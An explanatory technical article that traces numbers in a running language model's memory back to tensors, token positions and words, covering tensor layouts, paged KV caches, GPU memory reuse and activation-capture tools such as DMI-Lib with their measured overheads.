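# How the numbers in a running language model are traced to tensors, tokens and words

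## How a language model's computation is held in memory

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or part of a word, that could come next. Most current models that generate text are decoder-only transformers, a type of neural network that extends a text one piece at a time from left to right. Running such a model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers in large arrays. The numbers are stored at ordinary memory addresses, usually on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of these operations at once. Anyone who controls the machine can in principle copy the numbers.

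A copy of memory is a long string of unlabeled bytes. To learn what the model was doing, a reader must determine which array each number belongs to, what the number encodes and whether it affected the answer. That requires knowing how the computation runs. Even a prompt as short as "The cat sat on the" goes through every step of it.

### From text to integers

The network works only on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which assigns each token its integer. In an example from BentoML, a company that makes software for running models, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits the sentence "BentoML supports custom LLM inference." into nine tokens. Common words such as " supports" are one token each, including the space in front. The rare word "BentoML"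 is split into "B", "ento" and "ML", with the integers 33, 13969 and 4123.

These integers are labels, and 4123 is no closer in meaning to 4124 than to any other number. Each model family also assigns them differently, so a list of them is unreadable without the right tokenizer, which easily converts it back to text. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English text.

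If every word of "The cat sat on the" has its own vocabulary entry, the prompt makes five tokens. Their positions, counted from 0, run from 0 for "The" to 4 for the second "the". (Some models put a special start marker in front, which shifts everything by one.)

### The forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network, from token integers to scores for the next token. SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, is a convenient example because Exoscale's *Inside an LLM* (2026) lists the tensors in its file by name and shape. A tensor is an array of numbers with a shape, such as rows by columns. The first in the list, `model.embed_tokens.weight`, has 49,152 rows, one per vocabulary token, and 576 numbers in each row. The program looks up the rows for the prompt's five integers and puts them in a 5 by 576 array, which the network uses in place of the integers from then on.

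The 576 numbers at each position are the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. SmolLM2-135M has 30 layers, each containing an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feed-forward network (FFN). Both blocks first rescale their input to a standard size.

Attention moves information between positions. The block multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position 4, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position from 0 to 4 and divides by a constant. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become positive weights with a sum of 1. The update is the sum of the values under these weights, after one more matrix has mapped it back to 576 numbers. In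 the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, one attention unit (a "head") adds to position i the vector

Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, summed over all positions j ≤ i,

where xⱼ is the residual-stream vector at position j, aᵢⱼ is the softmax weight and W combines the value matrix with the output matrix. A layer has several heads, and their results add up. One of them might put most of its weight on "cat" and so carry information about the subject of the sentence to position 4.

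The MLP processes each position separately. In SmolLM2-135M, it expands the 576 numbers to 1,536, applies a non-linear function, and reduces the result back to 576 numbers, which are also added to the residual stream.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this additive view standard in interpretability research. After 30 layers, the vector at position 4 is the sum of 61 terms: the original embedding, 30 attention updates and 30 MLP updates. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which parts of the network affect one another across layers and positions. This makes the stream attractive to copy. However, the computer keeps only the running total, and nobody can recover the 61 terms from the final total alone.

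The residual-stream vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. To predict the next token, the program multiplies the final hidden state at position 4 by the unembedding, a matrix that produces one score, or logit, for each of the 49,152 vocabulary tokens. Exoscale's listing has no separate tensor for the unembedding because SmolLM2-135M reuses its embedding table. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the only candidates were "mat", with a logit of 3, and "sofa", with a logit of 1, "mat" would get about 88% and "sofa" 12%. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

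The residual stream is easy to interpret at the first and last layers. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it encodes little more than the current token at the first layer, and a single multiplication turns it into the prediction at the last. The layers in between have no built-in mapping to tokens.

### Why later tokens leave earlier states alone

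The condition j ≤ i in the attention formula makes the attention causal, which means that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. In "The cat sat on the", the vector at position 2 initially depends only on the token "sat". The first layer adds information from positions 0, 1 and 2, whose vectors so far depend only on their own tokens. The second layer draws on the same three positions, which still contain nothing from "on" or "the", and the same holds for every later layer. "The cat sat on the" and "The cat sat under a table" therefore produce the same hidden states at positions 0 to 2, apart from small rounding differences.

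It also follows that only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. But the state at position 4 need not be mainly about the token there. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream often uses part of its space for tokens other than the current one.

Inference, the ordinary use of a trained model, has two phases. In the prefill phase, the program processes all prompt tokens in parallel and must explicitly mask the positions after each token. In the decode phase, it generates one token at a time. Modular, another maker of software for running models, notes in its handbook that ordinary decoding needs no such mask because no later positions exist yet.

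Because the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, the program can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. In SmolLM2-135M, a key and a value have 192 numbers each, so 30 layers give 2 × 30 × 192 = 11,520 numbers per token. Large models need far more. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* calculates 327,680 bytes per token for Llama-3.1-70B (two vectors, 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head, 2 bytes per number) and cites 40 GB for a single request of 128,000 tokens. The program discards queries after using them, and it can overwrite one layer's hidden states once the next layer has used them. The KV cache stays in memory while the reply grows, so it is the longest-lasting trace of a prompt inside the running model.

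### Weights, activations and number formats

All these tensors hold either weights or activations. Training fixes the weights, which are then the same for every prompt. Adding up the shapes in Exoscale's listing gives 134,515,008 weights for SmolLM2-135M. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, such as hidden states, queries, keys, values and logits. For the five-token prompt, the residual stream has 5 × 576 = 2,880 numbers at each layer. Anyone can check a weight of an open model against the published file, but an activation has no such reference copy, so checking one requires computing it again from the input and the weights.

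Each number takes up a fixed number of bits, and the format determines what those bits stand for. The 32-bit format fp32 has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the scale of the number) and 23 for the digits. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps the sign and the 8 exponent bits but has only 7 bits for the digits. It covers nearly the same range as fp32 but is accurate to only two or three significant decimal digits, so it stores 0.1 as 0.10009765625. The same two bytes, read as a plain integer, are 15,821. Bytes copied from memory could be in either format, and someone who guesses wrong gets meaningless values that may look like real data.

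Four-bit formats can distinguish only 16 values, so the file also stores a scale for each small block of weights. With a scale of 0.02, the stored integer 5 stands for 0.10. Such coarse numbers are used because they save space. Harvard Edge calculates in *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) that the weights of Llama-3 70B take 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. One model can also mix formats. In the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B described in *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, NVIDIA converted only the linear operations inside the transformer blocks, which still cut the memory requirement by about half.

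### From the model file to the registers

Before a model can run, its weights must be loaded from a file on disk into the GPU's main memory, also called global or device memory. According to Modular, this memory also holds the KV cache and the activations. The chip's many multiprocessors do the arithmetic, and each has a small amount of much faster storage. A program that runs on the GPU is called a kernel. It carries out one or more tensor operations and divides the work among many parallel threads, which are grouped into blocks.

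NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Hopper GPU Architecture* gives the sizes below, which are for the H100, a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels* describes the access rules and lifetimes of main memory, shared memory and registers.

| Storage | Size on an H100 | Who has access | How long the contents last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | up to 80 GB | all threads | until the program frees them or ends |
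| L2 cache | 50 MB | all multiprocessors | until other data displace them |
| Shared memory | up to 228 KB per multiprocessor | one block of threads | one kernel |
| Registers | 65,536 of 32 bits each (256 KB) per multiprocessor | one thread | one kernel at most |

The term "local memory" has two meanings. NVIDIA uses it for memory that is private to a thread and holds data that does not fit into the registers, although this memory is physically part of main memory. OpenCL, a programming standard that several manufacturers support, uses it for the on-chip storage that NVIDIA calls "shared memory".

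Most register contents last for less than one whole kernel. Each number of a query vector in SmolLM2-135M, for example, is a sum of 576 products. In the simplest kind of kernel, a thread loads one activation and one weight into registers, multiplies them, adds the product to a running sum in another register, and repeats this 576 times. The first 575 sums are intermediate and correspond to nothing in the model's equations. The thread writes the finished sum to main memory, often after rounding it from fp32 to bf16, and reuses the registers for the next number. A snapshot of the registers at a random moment would mostly contain unfinished sums, copies of weights, and bookkeeping values such as loop counters and addresses.

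A kernel can pass its results to a later kernel only by writing them to main memory, as NVIDIA explains. Engineers often merge several operations into one kernel, and then some values named in the model's equations are never written there. A model may also be too large for one GPU. Llama-3 70B, for example, takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is more than one H100 can hold, so it has to run on several GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes one way to do this in training, which is to split individual weight tensors into chunks on different devices. Operators use the same method when they serve large models, so a single tensor may be spread across several GPUs.

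The "register tokens" of vision transformers are extra input vectors that researchers add alongside the pieces of an image. They are unrelated to hardware registers.

### Location, decoding and explanation

We can ask three questions about any number from a running model. The first is location: which tensor, layer, position and coordinate does the number belong to? The second is decoding: what information does it carry, for instance about which words were in the prompt? The third is explanation: would the model's answer have been different if the number had been different? The research literature uses the word "location" differently. When Ferrando and colleagues write of "localizing" behaviour, they mean finding the parts of the model responsible for a prediction, which belongs under explanation here.

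An exact answer to the first question can leave the third unanswered. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Suppose the stream had only two coordinates, the final hidden state were (3, 1), and the unembedding vectors were (1, 0) for "mat" and (0, 1) for "sofa". A logit is the dot product of the hidden state with the token's unembedding vector, so the logits would be 3 for "mat" and 1 for "sofa".

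Rotating all three vectors by 90 degrees gives a second model, in which the hidden state is (−1, 3), the vector for "mat" is (0, 1) and the vector for "sofa" is (−1, 0). The logits are still 3 for "mat" and 1 for "sofa", so no user could tell the two models apart. But the first coordinate of the final hidden state, which has the same address in both models, is 3 in the first and −1 in the second. If an experimenter sets that coordinate to zero in the first model, the logit for "mat" falls to 0 and "sofa" becomes the top prediction. In the second model, the same change moves the logit for "sofa" to 0, and "mat" remains the top prediction with a logit of 3.

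## Finding the tensor and token behind a memory address

To identify the number at address 0x7f064c12d688 in a GPU's main memory, someone needs to know which tensor covers that address and how the program arranged that tensor in memory. They can then use division to find the number's position in the tensor. The "0x" marks the address as hexadecimal, or base 16, which is how programmers usually write addresses. The examples below mostly use Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 residual-stream numbers per position, with a prompt of 200 tokens.

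### Strides and offsets

Most open language models run in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. According to PyTorch's *torch.Storage* (2016), a tensor consists of a storage, which is a one-dimensional array of bytes, and four pieces of metadata: data type, shape, stride and offset. In one of its examples, a tensor of three ones in fp32 has a storage of twelve bytes, the sequence 0, 0, 128, 63 repeated three times. Only the metadata specifies that these bytes are three numbers.

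PyTorch's *Tensor Attributes* defines the stride of a dimension as the jump in memory from one element to the next along that dimension. An array with 2 rows of 5 numbers has strides (5, 1), because the next row starts five elements later and the next column one element later. The address of any element is therefore

address = base + bytes per element × (i₀ × s₀ + i₁ × s₁ + …),

where the base is the address of the tensor's first element, the i's are the indices and the s's are the strides.

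In bf16, the residual stream after one layer is a tensor of shape [1, 200, 4096], for one prompt, 200 positions and 4,096 coordinates. Its strides are (819,200, 4,096, 1), and it takes up 1,638,400 bytes. If the tensor starts at 0x7f064c000000, the address above is 1,234,568 bytes past the start. Each number takes up two bytes, so this is element 617,284. Dividing by 4,096 gives 150 with a remainder of 2,884, so the number is coordinate 2,884 at position 150.

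The base must be the address where the tensor's data starts, which can differ from the start of its storage. A program that needs only the last 100 positions can create a view, a second tensor that uses the same bytes. This view has an offset of 409,600 elements. Our number's index is 50 in the view and 150 in the original tensor, where the index matches the token's position in the prompt.

### From the position to the text

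Position 150 is an index into the list of token integers that the program passed to the model. The tokenizer converts the integer at that index to text. Many tokenizers can also give the token's start and end in the original prompt, such as characters 588 to 592.

This works only with the full list of tokens that the model received. Llama 3.1's tokenizer normally puts a start marker at position 0, and chat software adds more markers and often a block of instructions that the user never sees. Counting 150 tokens from the user's first word would therefore give the wrong token.

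### Weights and the safetensors header

Weights are easier to trace because the published file lists where each tensor is stored. Many open models use the safetensors format from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* specifies that the first 8 bytes of the file give the length of a header, which is structured text listing every tensor's name, data type, shape, and start and end bytes. The rest of the file is the data, packed without gaps in row-major order, meaning the last index changes fastest. The start and end bytes count from the beginning of the data, so a tensor's position in the file is its start byte plus the length of the header plus 8.

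For example, a file might have a header of 30,368 bytes whose first entry is `model.embed_tokens.weight`, an fp32 tensor with shape [49152, 576] that occupies bytes 0 to 113,246,208 of the data. To find what is at byte 10,000,000 of the file, we subtract 30,376 (the header plus the 8 bytes before it), which gives byte 9,969,624 of the data. This byte is inside the embedding table. Dividing by 4 gives element 2,492,406, and dividing that by 576 gives row 4,327 and column 54.

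The row number here is a token's ID in the vocabulary, whereas row 150 of the residual stream was a position in one particular prompt.

The header covers only the file. When the program loads the weights into GPU memory, they get new addresses. The program keeps its own table of names and tensors, which can be used to find each tensor's base address. Serving software may also merge matrices as it loads them, such as a layer's query, key and value matrices, so the names in the file do not always match the tensors in memory one to one. Once loaded, the weights normally stay in place while the program runs, so one lookup is enough.

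### The paged KV cache

Llama-3.1-8B's KV cache has 8 heads of 128 numbers in each layer, like the 70B model's, but only 32 layers, so each token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). The length of a reply isn't known in advance, so reserving one continuous stretch of memory for the longest possible reply would waste much of it.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, therefore divides the cache into blocks that each have room for a fixed number of tokens. The idea comes from the way operating systems manage memory. As Red Hat (2025) explains, the tokens of a request are consecutive in its logical blocks, but the physical blocks that hold them can be anywhere in the cache. A block table records which physical block belongs to which logical one.

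With 16 tokens per block, position 150 is slot 6 of logical block 9, because 150 = 9 × 16 + 6. If the block table maps this logical block to physical block 41, the key and value are in physical slot 41 × 16 + 6 = 662. The documentation of AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, reproduces the vLLM code for this calculation.

A "physical" block number is an index into a large tensor, so finding the bytes also requires the tensor's strides. If one layer's keys are in a bf16 tensor of shape [number of blocks, 16, 8, 128] and position 150 is in slot 6 of block 41, coordinate 68 of head 3 at that position is element 41 × 16,384 + 6 × 1,024 + 3 × 128 + 68 = 678,340. Each bf16 element takes two bytes, so this one starts at byte 1,356,680 of the tensor.

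Going from an address back to a token is harder. It is easy to work out that byte 1,356,680 is in slot 6 of block 41. But the table maps requests to blocks, so one has to search it for entry 41, which may appear twice because vLLM can let requests that begin with the same text share physical blocks. vLLM identifies a block by a hash (a short code calculated from data) of its tokens and all tokens before them. Sharing is safe because causal attention gives identical beginnings identical keys and values. When two requests share the block, the search still leads to a single token and position, but to both requests.

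The reader also needs to know the block size, which is configurable. One copy of the vLLM documentation gives a default of 16 tokens and another gives 64. With blocks of 64, position 150 would be slot 22 of logical block 2. The memory manager and the attention kernel can also use different block sizes at the same time. In an example in vLLM's source code, the manager allocates blocks of 32 tokens and the kernel works with blocks of 16, so each of the manager's block numbers becomes two. The manager's block 41 would appear in the table as 82 and 83.

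### One offset in five tensors

The data type and the strides affect the result as much as the base address. This table shows what is at byte offset 1,234,568 in five tensors.

| Tensor | What is at the offset |
|---|---|
| Residual stream in bf16, [1, 200, 4096] | position 150, coordinate 2,884 |
| Residual stream in fp32, [1, 200, 4096] | position 75, coordinate 1,442 |
| Queries in bf16, [32, 200, 128], as a transposed view | head 22, position 150, coordinate 68 |
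| Queries in bf16, [32, 200, 128], copied into that order | head 24, position 22, coordinate 68 |
| 4-bit weight matrix, [4096, 4096] | row 602, columns 3,344 and 3,345 |

Llama-3.1-8B computes its queries as 200 rows of 4,096 numbers, and the attention code treats each row as 32 heads of 128 numbers. It then swaps two dimensions so that the heads come first. PyTorch's *Tensor Views* (2026) explains that a transpose like this moves no data and changes only how the program interprets them. The strides become (128, 4,096, 1), and the formula still gives position 150. If the program then calls `contiguous()`, PyTorch copies the numbers into the new order, and the same offset belongs to another head and another token. The transposed tensor and the copy have the same shape and data type, so someone who knows only those cannot tell which tensor they have.

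In the 4-bit matrix, one address covers two weights. PyTorch's packed 4-bit type puts two values into each byte, and operations such as transposing move whole bytes without separating the pair. Recovering the weights' values also requires a scale. If every 32 consecutive weights in a row share one, the scale for these two is in row 602, column 104 of a scale table. Many formats store that table as a separate tensor with its own name and address, so reading a single weight takes two lookups.

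### Memory that changes hands

For activations, which tensor an address belongs to also depends on when the address is read, because PyTorch reuses memory. PyTorch gets large pieces of memory from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, and divides them up itself. *A guide to PyTorch’s CUDA Caching Allocator* (zdevito, 2022) describes how the allocator, the part of PyTorch that hands out memory, worked as of August 2022. For a tensor of 1.6 MB, the allocator would request 20 MB and cut a block from it, leaving room for eleven more tensors of the same size. When the program no longer needs a tensor, its block goes back to a pool. The next request gets the smallest free block that is large enough.

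The layers of Llama-3.1-8B all have the same shapes, so the program keeps requesting memory blocks of the same sizes. One layer's hidden states can easily get the address that an earlier layer's hidden states had just used. A reader with an outdated map would then find the correct position and coordinate but the wrong layer, and would see nothing odd about the number.

A correct map from addresses to tensors has to give the time as a point in the GPU's queue of operations, for instance after a particular kernel. Clock time is not enough because the CPU adds operations to this queue, called a stream, and runs ahead of the GPU, which carries them out in order. As zdevito explains, the allocator can give a freed block to a new tensor before the GPU has finished the last kernel that uses the old one. This is safe because the GPU will finish that kernel before it starts the one that uses the new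 tensor, but until then the allocator's records list the new tensor while the bytes still belong to the old one.

PyTorch can record this history. Its *Understanding CUDA Memory Usage* (2023) describes snapshots that list the address, size and state of every block, and the lines of code that requested it. The viewer labels a block with its address and a counter, as in `b7f064c000000_0`, where the final 0 distinguishes this use of the address from later ones. Recording an event takes about two microseconds, which PyTorch's developers consider fast enough for production, but each record takes up several kilobytes.

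The snapshots alone do not identify every tensor. A typical program runs all its layers in a loop, so the same lines of code request memory for layer 3 and layer 20, and a reader has to count the events to tell them apart. The snapshots also omit memory that other software gets directly from CUDA, including memory used by NCCL, a library that GPUs use to exchange data. vLLM reserves the KV cache when it starts and manages it on its own, so the cache appears in the snapshots as a few large blocks that stay in use, and only vLLM's block table shows what is inside them.

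That table also changes. vLLM has functions that move and swap its rows, so row 3 can belong to a different request one step later. When a request ends, vLLM sets the entries in its row to zero, a number it never assigns to a real block. This doesn't change the keys and values, but the table no longer shows which request they belonged to.

### Several users and several GPUs

A server usually processes many requests in one forward pass. vLLM puts their tokens one after another into the same tensor, so the row number no longer gives the token's position. If three requests contribute 100, 80 and 20 tokens, the tensor again has 200 rows, and row 150 holds the token with index 50 among the second request's tokens. During decoding, most requests contribute only one token each. If the batch has 200 such requests, row 150 belongs to the 151st, at whatever position its reply has reached. To track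 this, vLLM keeps one array with the row where each request starts and another with the position of every token. Software that instead pads short prompts on the left also shifts the rows, so with 50 padding tokens in front, row 150 holds position 100 of the prompt.

When a large model is split across GPUs, a reader also needs to know which GPU an address is on. Serving software usually runs a separate process for each GPU, and each process has its own addresses, so the same address can exist on several GPUs with different contents. The tensors on each GPU are also incomplete. If four GPUs share the 8 key and value heads of Llama-3.1-8B, each GPU holds two, and the first head on the last GPU is head 6 of the model, counting from 0. Each GPU then stores only 32 KiB of the cache per token.

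Some of these partial tensors look complete because they have the full shape. When four GPUs split an attention block by heads, each GPU computes a 200 by 4,096 update from its own heads only, and the software then adds the four updates. If the GPUs have 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 for one coordinate, the model's update there is 0.7, but no GPU stores that value until the addition.

vLLM can also split the cache by tokens. If two GPUs take turns, the first gets the even positions and the second the odd ones. Position 150 is then the 76th token on the first GPU, in slot 11 of logical block 4, with 16 tokens per block.

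All the addresses so far are virtual, and the GPU translates them into physical locations with a page table. A program running on the machine never notices this translation, but an observer who reads the memory from outside the serving software does. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) lists the page mapping and the records of tensor placement among the information that such an observer lacks.

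In a busy server, a full lookup therefore requires the device, the process and the point in the queue to identify the tensor, and then the batch records or the block table to identify the request and the token. The software that runs the model keeps track of all of this. It is much easier to save the labels while the software still has them, and capture systems such as the one in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) copy a description along with each tensor.

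Another possibility is to fix the layout in advance. C-Kernel-Engine's *Deterministic Memory Layout* describes a small project that generates a program for a given model. Every weight and activation has an offset that stays the same in every run, and a file lists them all. The published sample of that file can't be a real layout, because it puts a query matrix of 1,605,632 bytes at offset 0x0A2400 and the key matrix only 9,216 bytes later, so the two would overlap. A correct file would make it easy to find the tensor, but the program would write new activations to the same places for every token, so a reader would also have to know which token the program was working on.

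## Copying activations out of a running model

Researchers usually save an activation together with its label by adding a copying step to the program that runs the model. A PyTorch model consists of modules, each with its own code for turning an input into an output. A module can contain smaller modules, so a layer, its attention block and the query matrix inside that block are all modules. A researcher can attach a function called a forward hook to a module, and PyTorch calls the hook with the module's input and output whenever the module finishes running.

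A hook on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B receives a tensor of shape [1, 200, 4096] when the prompt is 200 tokens long, and can copy it to the CPU's memory. The researcher doesn't have to calculate any memory addresses, because they chose the layer and the tensor comes with its shape. If the hook returns a different tensor, PyTorch uses that one for the rest of the forward pass, so researchers can also use hooks to change an activation and test its effect.

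A hook can copy only the inputs and outputs of a module. Llama models, for example, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its token's position, which is how attention takes word order into account. In Hugging Face's code for these models, the rotation is a plain function call inside the attention module. A hook can copy the queries as they leave the query matrix, but not the rotated queries that the model compares with the keys.

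### Capture libraries

TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, avoids this limit by replacing the model's code with its own implementation, which has a named capture point at almost every step. One call runs a prompt and returns the activations under names such as `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`, for the attention weights of layer 0. Yu and colleagues consider the library unsuitable for serving users because its implementation replaces the optimized one. nnsight, another research library, works on an existing PyTorch model. Researchers write code that refers to internal tensors, and nnsight runs it during the forward pass.

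Some serving software can capture activations itself. vLLM can now save the hidden states of selected layers, along with the token integers, in safetensors files, as ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* explains. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in that can also save queries and keys or change hidden states while the model is generating. A configuration file lists what to capture. In the paper's example, the file lists 41 attention heads in IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, and the plug-in saves only the last token's query. A second program uses the saved queries and keys to calculate how strongly these heads attend to the operator's instructions. Low attention may mean that the prompt contains an injection, which is text meant to override those instructions.

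### Why ordinary hooks are slow

One bf16 hidden state per layer in Llama-3.1-8B takes up 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB, per token, twice the size of the token's entry in the KV cache. A 200-token prompt produces 50 MiB. For a larger model, with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per hidden state, *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) calculates about 1.97 GB for 1,500 tokens, or 5.9 GB with the attention and MLP outputs included. Methods for decoding the vectors can require even more points per layer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reads 482 points in LLaMA-3.3-70B, six per layer plus two more, or 7.9 MB per token in bf16.

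The activations have to cross the connection between the GPU and the CPU, which is far slower than the GPU's own memory. A simple hook copies the tensor across and pauses the computation until the copy is complete.

Python hooks also prevent serving software from using CUDA graphs, which save time by letting the GPU replay a recorded sequence of kernels after a single command from the CPU. No Python code runs during a replay, so a model with these hooks has to launch its kernels one by one.

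Yu and colleagues measured both slowdowns on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, using 64 prompts of 128 tokens each. PyTorch hooks made the prefill step take 114.4% longer and a decode step 116.7% longer. Hugging Face's built-in option for returning hidden states and logits barely changes the computation but makes it wait for the transfer. It added 106.2% in prefill but only 11.3% in decode, where each request contributes a single token. The volume of data therefore causes a serious slowdown mainly in prefill, while most of the slowdown in decode comes from losing the CUDA graph.

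### How DMI-Lib copies a tensor

DMI-Lib, Yu and colleagues' capture library, avoids both problems by making a quick copy inside the GPU and leaving the rest to the CPU. Suppose a researcher wants the hidden states after layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B for the earlier batch of three requests, with 100, 80 and 20 tokens.

Before the model runs, the researcher adds a HookPoint at that point in its code. This takes two lines. Because a HookPoint is a module, it can go between any two operations in PyTorch code, including those inside another module. The serving software schedules the requests and tokens for each pass beforehand, so DMI-Lib can queue labels on the CPU in advance, in the order in which the HookPoints will run. Each label gives the request IDs, token ranges, shape and data type of one expected tensor.

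When the forward pass reaches the HookPoint, a kernel copies the tensor to a ring buffer, a reserved area of GPU memory where writing returns to the beginning after it reaches the end. Once the copy is made, the model can continue and reuse the original tensor's memory. The copying kernel is part of the CUDA graph, so the GPU replays it with the rest of the graph.

After the copy, the kernel writes a 64-byte note to a second, smaller ring that the CPU can check with little overhead. The note contains the position and length of the copied data and a flag that marks the data as ready. A CPU thread keeps checking this ring for notes. When enough data is ready or a time limit has passed, the thread transfers the data to CPU memory in one batch while the GPU works on later layers.

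The bytes still have no label. DMI-Lib takes the first label from the queue, restores the shape and data type, and cuts the tensor into rows 0 to 99 for the first request, 100 to 179 for the second and 180 to 199 for the third. The pieces then go into a database. DMI-Lib matches data to labels by their order, so one missing label would put every later tensor under the wrong name.

If several GPUs share the model, each GPU has its own rings and labels the data with its position in the group. Anyone who uses the data later has to join the parts.

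### Measured overhead

Yu and colleagues ran 500 requests from two collections of chatbot conversations on an H100 and compared each tool with the same software running without capture. In the lighter test, they copied one hidden state per layer, the final normalized state, and the logits. In the heavier test, they used seven hooks per layer, for a total of 252 on Qwen3-4B, 224 on Llama-3.1-8B and 280 on Qwen3-14B. The table gives the range of overheads, with the average in parentheses.

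| Tool | One hidden state per layer | Seven hooks per layer |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.0–3.3% (1.9%) | 0.4–6.8% (3.6%) |
| Hugging Face outputs with a rewritten generation loop | 20.0–42.5% (29.1%) | not supported |
| PyTorch hooks | no range given | 34.0–59.8% (46.9%) |
| nnsight | 21.4–57.2% (39.1%) | 54.1–71.2% (62.3%) |

The system's developers ran the measurements and set up the competing tools themselves. They also kept the database in memory. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, the run took 389.1 seconds with the database in memory and 402.7 seconds, or 3.5% longer, with it on disk.

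ProjectDMX's later comparison, *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, reports higher overhead for small batches than the group had reported earlier. On an A100, an older data-centre GPU, DMI-Lib reduced the prefill speed of Qwen3-4B by 14.0% when the model processed one prompt at a time, while vLLM's own extraction function reduced it by 20.4%. At larger batch sizes, DMI-Lib's overhead was 15 to 17 times lower than vLLM's, although it captured about 13 times as much data per token.

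Yu and colleagues also tested live serving, with requests arriving at random times. DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per output token at up to 16 requests per second. For example, the time for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. With the vLLM Hook plug-in, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token even at one request per second, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds without capture.

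That result is for the plug-in's original version, which stopped the computation for every copy and prevented CUDA graph replay. Ko and colleagues have since rebuilt it so that capture is part of the CUDA graph by default, as in DMI-Lib. They describe the remaining decoding overhead as small but give no figures, so it is unclear whether the plug-in or DMI-Lib is faster today.

### When there is too much data

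The speed of the connection to the CPU limits every design. If the hooks produce 30 GB per second and the connection carries 20, a 2 GB ring buffer fills in 0.2 seconds and a 4 GB one in 0.4 seconds.

Yu and colleagues produced this situation by turning on all 325 hooks during prefill. DMI-Lib's overhead rose to between 574.9% and 725.9%, not far below the 807.0% for PyTorch hooks. Making the ring larger only delayed the slowdown. The volume was huge partly because the hooks included the attention weights, whose number grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt of 2,000 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 2,000 × 2,000 attention weights in each layer, counting the masked ones. In bf16, the attention weights for all 32 layers would take up 8.2 GB, compared with about 0.5 GB for the hidden states.

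A user of DMI-Lib can turn off some of the hooks beforehand or choose what happens when the ring fills up. By default, the model waits, which keeps the record complete but delays the answers. Alternatively, DMI-Lib can stop recording some requests, starting either with the newest or with those that don't match a pattern the user has set. In one overload test, recording fewer requests reduced the overhead from 692.0% to 55.8%.

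The requests that DMI-Lib drops are the ones that arrive when the server is busiest, so anyone using the record as evidence is working with a sample that isn't random.

Desai and colleagues save space differently, by storing the hidden states during generation and decoding them all at the end. Decoding turns the 4,096 numbers of a Llama-3.1-8B hidden state into about 128,000 scores, so the states take less space to store. At each step, their software copies only the newest token's state, which avoids copying any state twice. On four GPUs, Llama-3.1-8B generated about 25 tokens per second with this method, compared with 0.6 for their reimplementation of an earlier tool. Much of that gap arises because the earlier tool runs the model again for every layer.

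### Attention weights that never reach main memory

Most serving software computes attention with a merged, or fused, kernel that writes only the final result to main memory. The best-known is FlashAttention. A simple implementation would write out the full matrix of scores, apply softmax and read the matrix back to compute the weighted sum of the values. FlashAttention goes through the keys and values in blocks instead and keeps three running results for each query: the largest score so far, m, a sum of exponentials, ℓ, and a weighted sum of values, o. For a new block with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, it sets m′ to the larger of m and the block's highest score and computes

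ℓ′ = e^(m−m′) ℓ + Σ e^(sⱼ−m′)

o′ = e^(m−m′) o + Σ e^(sⱼ−m′) vⱼ.

The factor e^(m−m′) adjusts the earlier sums to the new maximum. After the last block, the output is o divided by ℓ.

For example, take three tokens with scores 1, 0 and 2 and, for simplicity, single numbers as values: 10, 20 and 30. If the first block contains the first two tokens, it gives m = 1, ℓ = 1.37 and o = 17.36. The third token changes these to m = 2, ℓ = 1.50 and o = 36.39, and the output is 24.2. Ordinary softmax gives the same output from the weights 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The fused kernel never computes those weights because it divides only once, at the end. Even a perfect copy of its registers would contain only the exponentials needed to calculate the weights.

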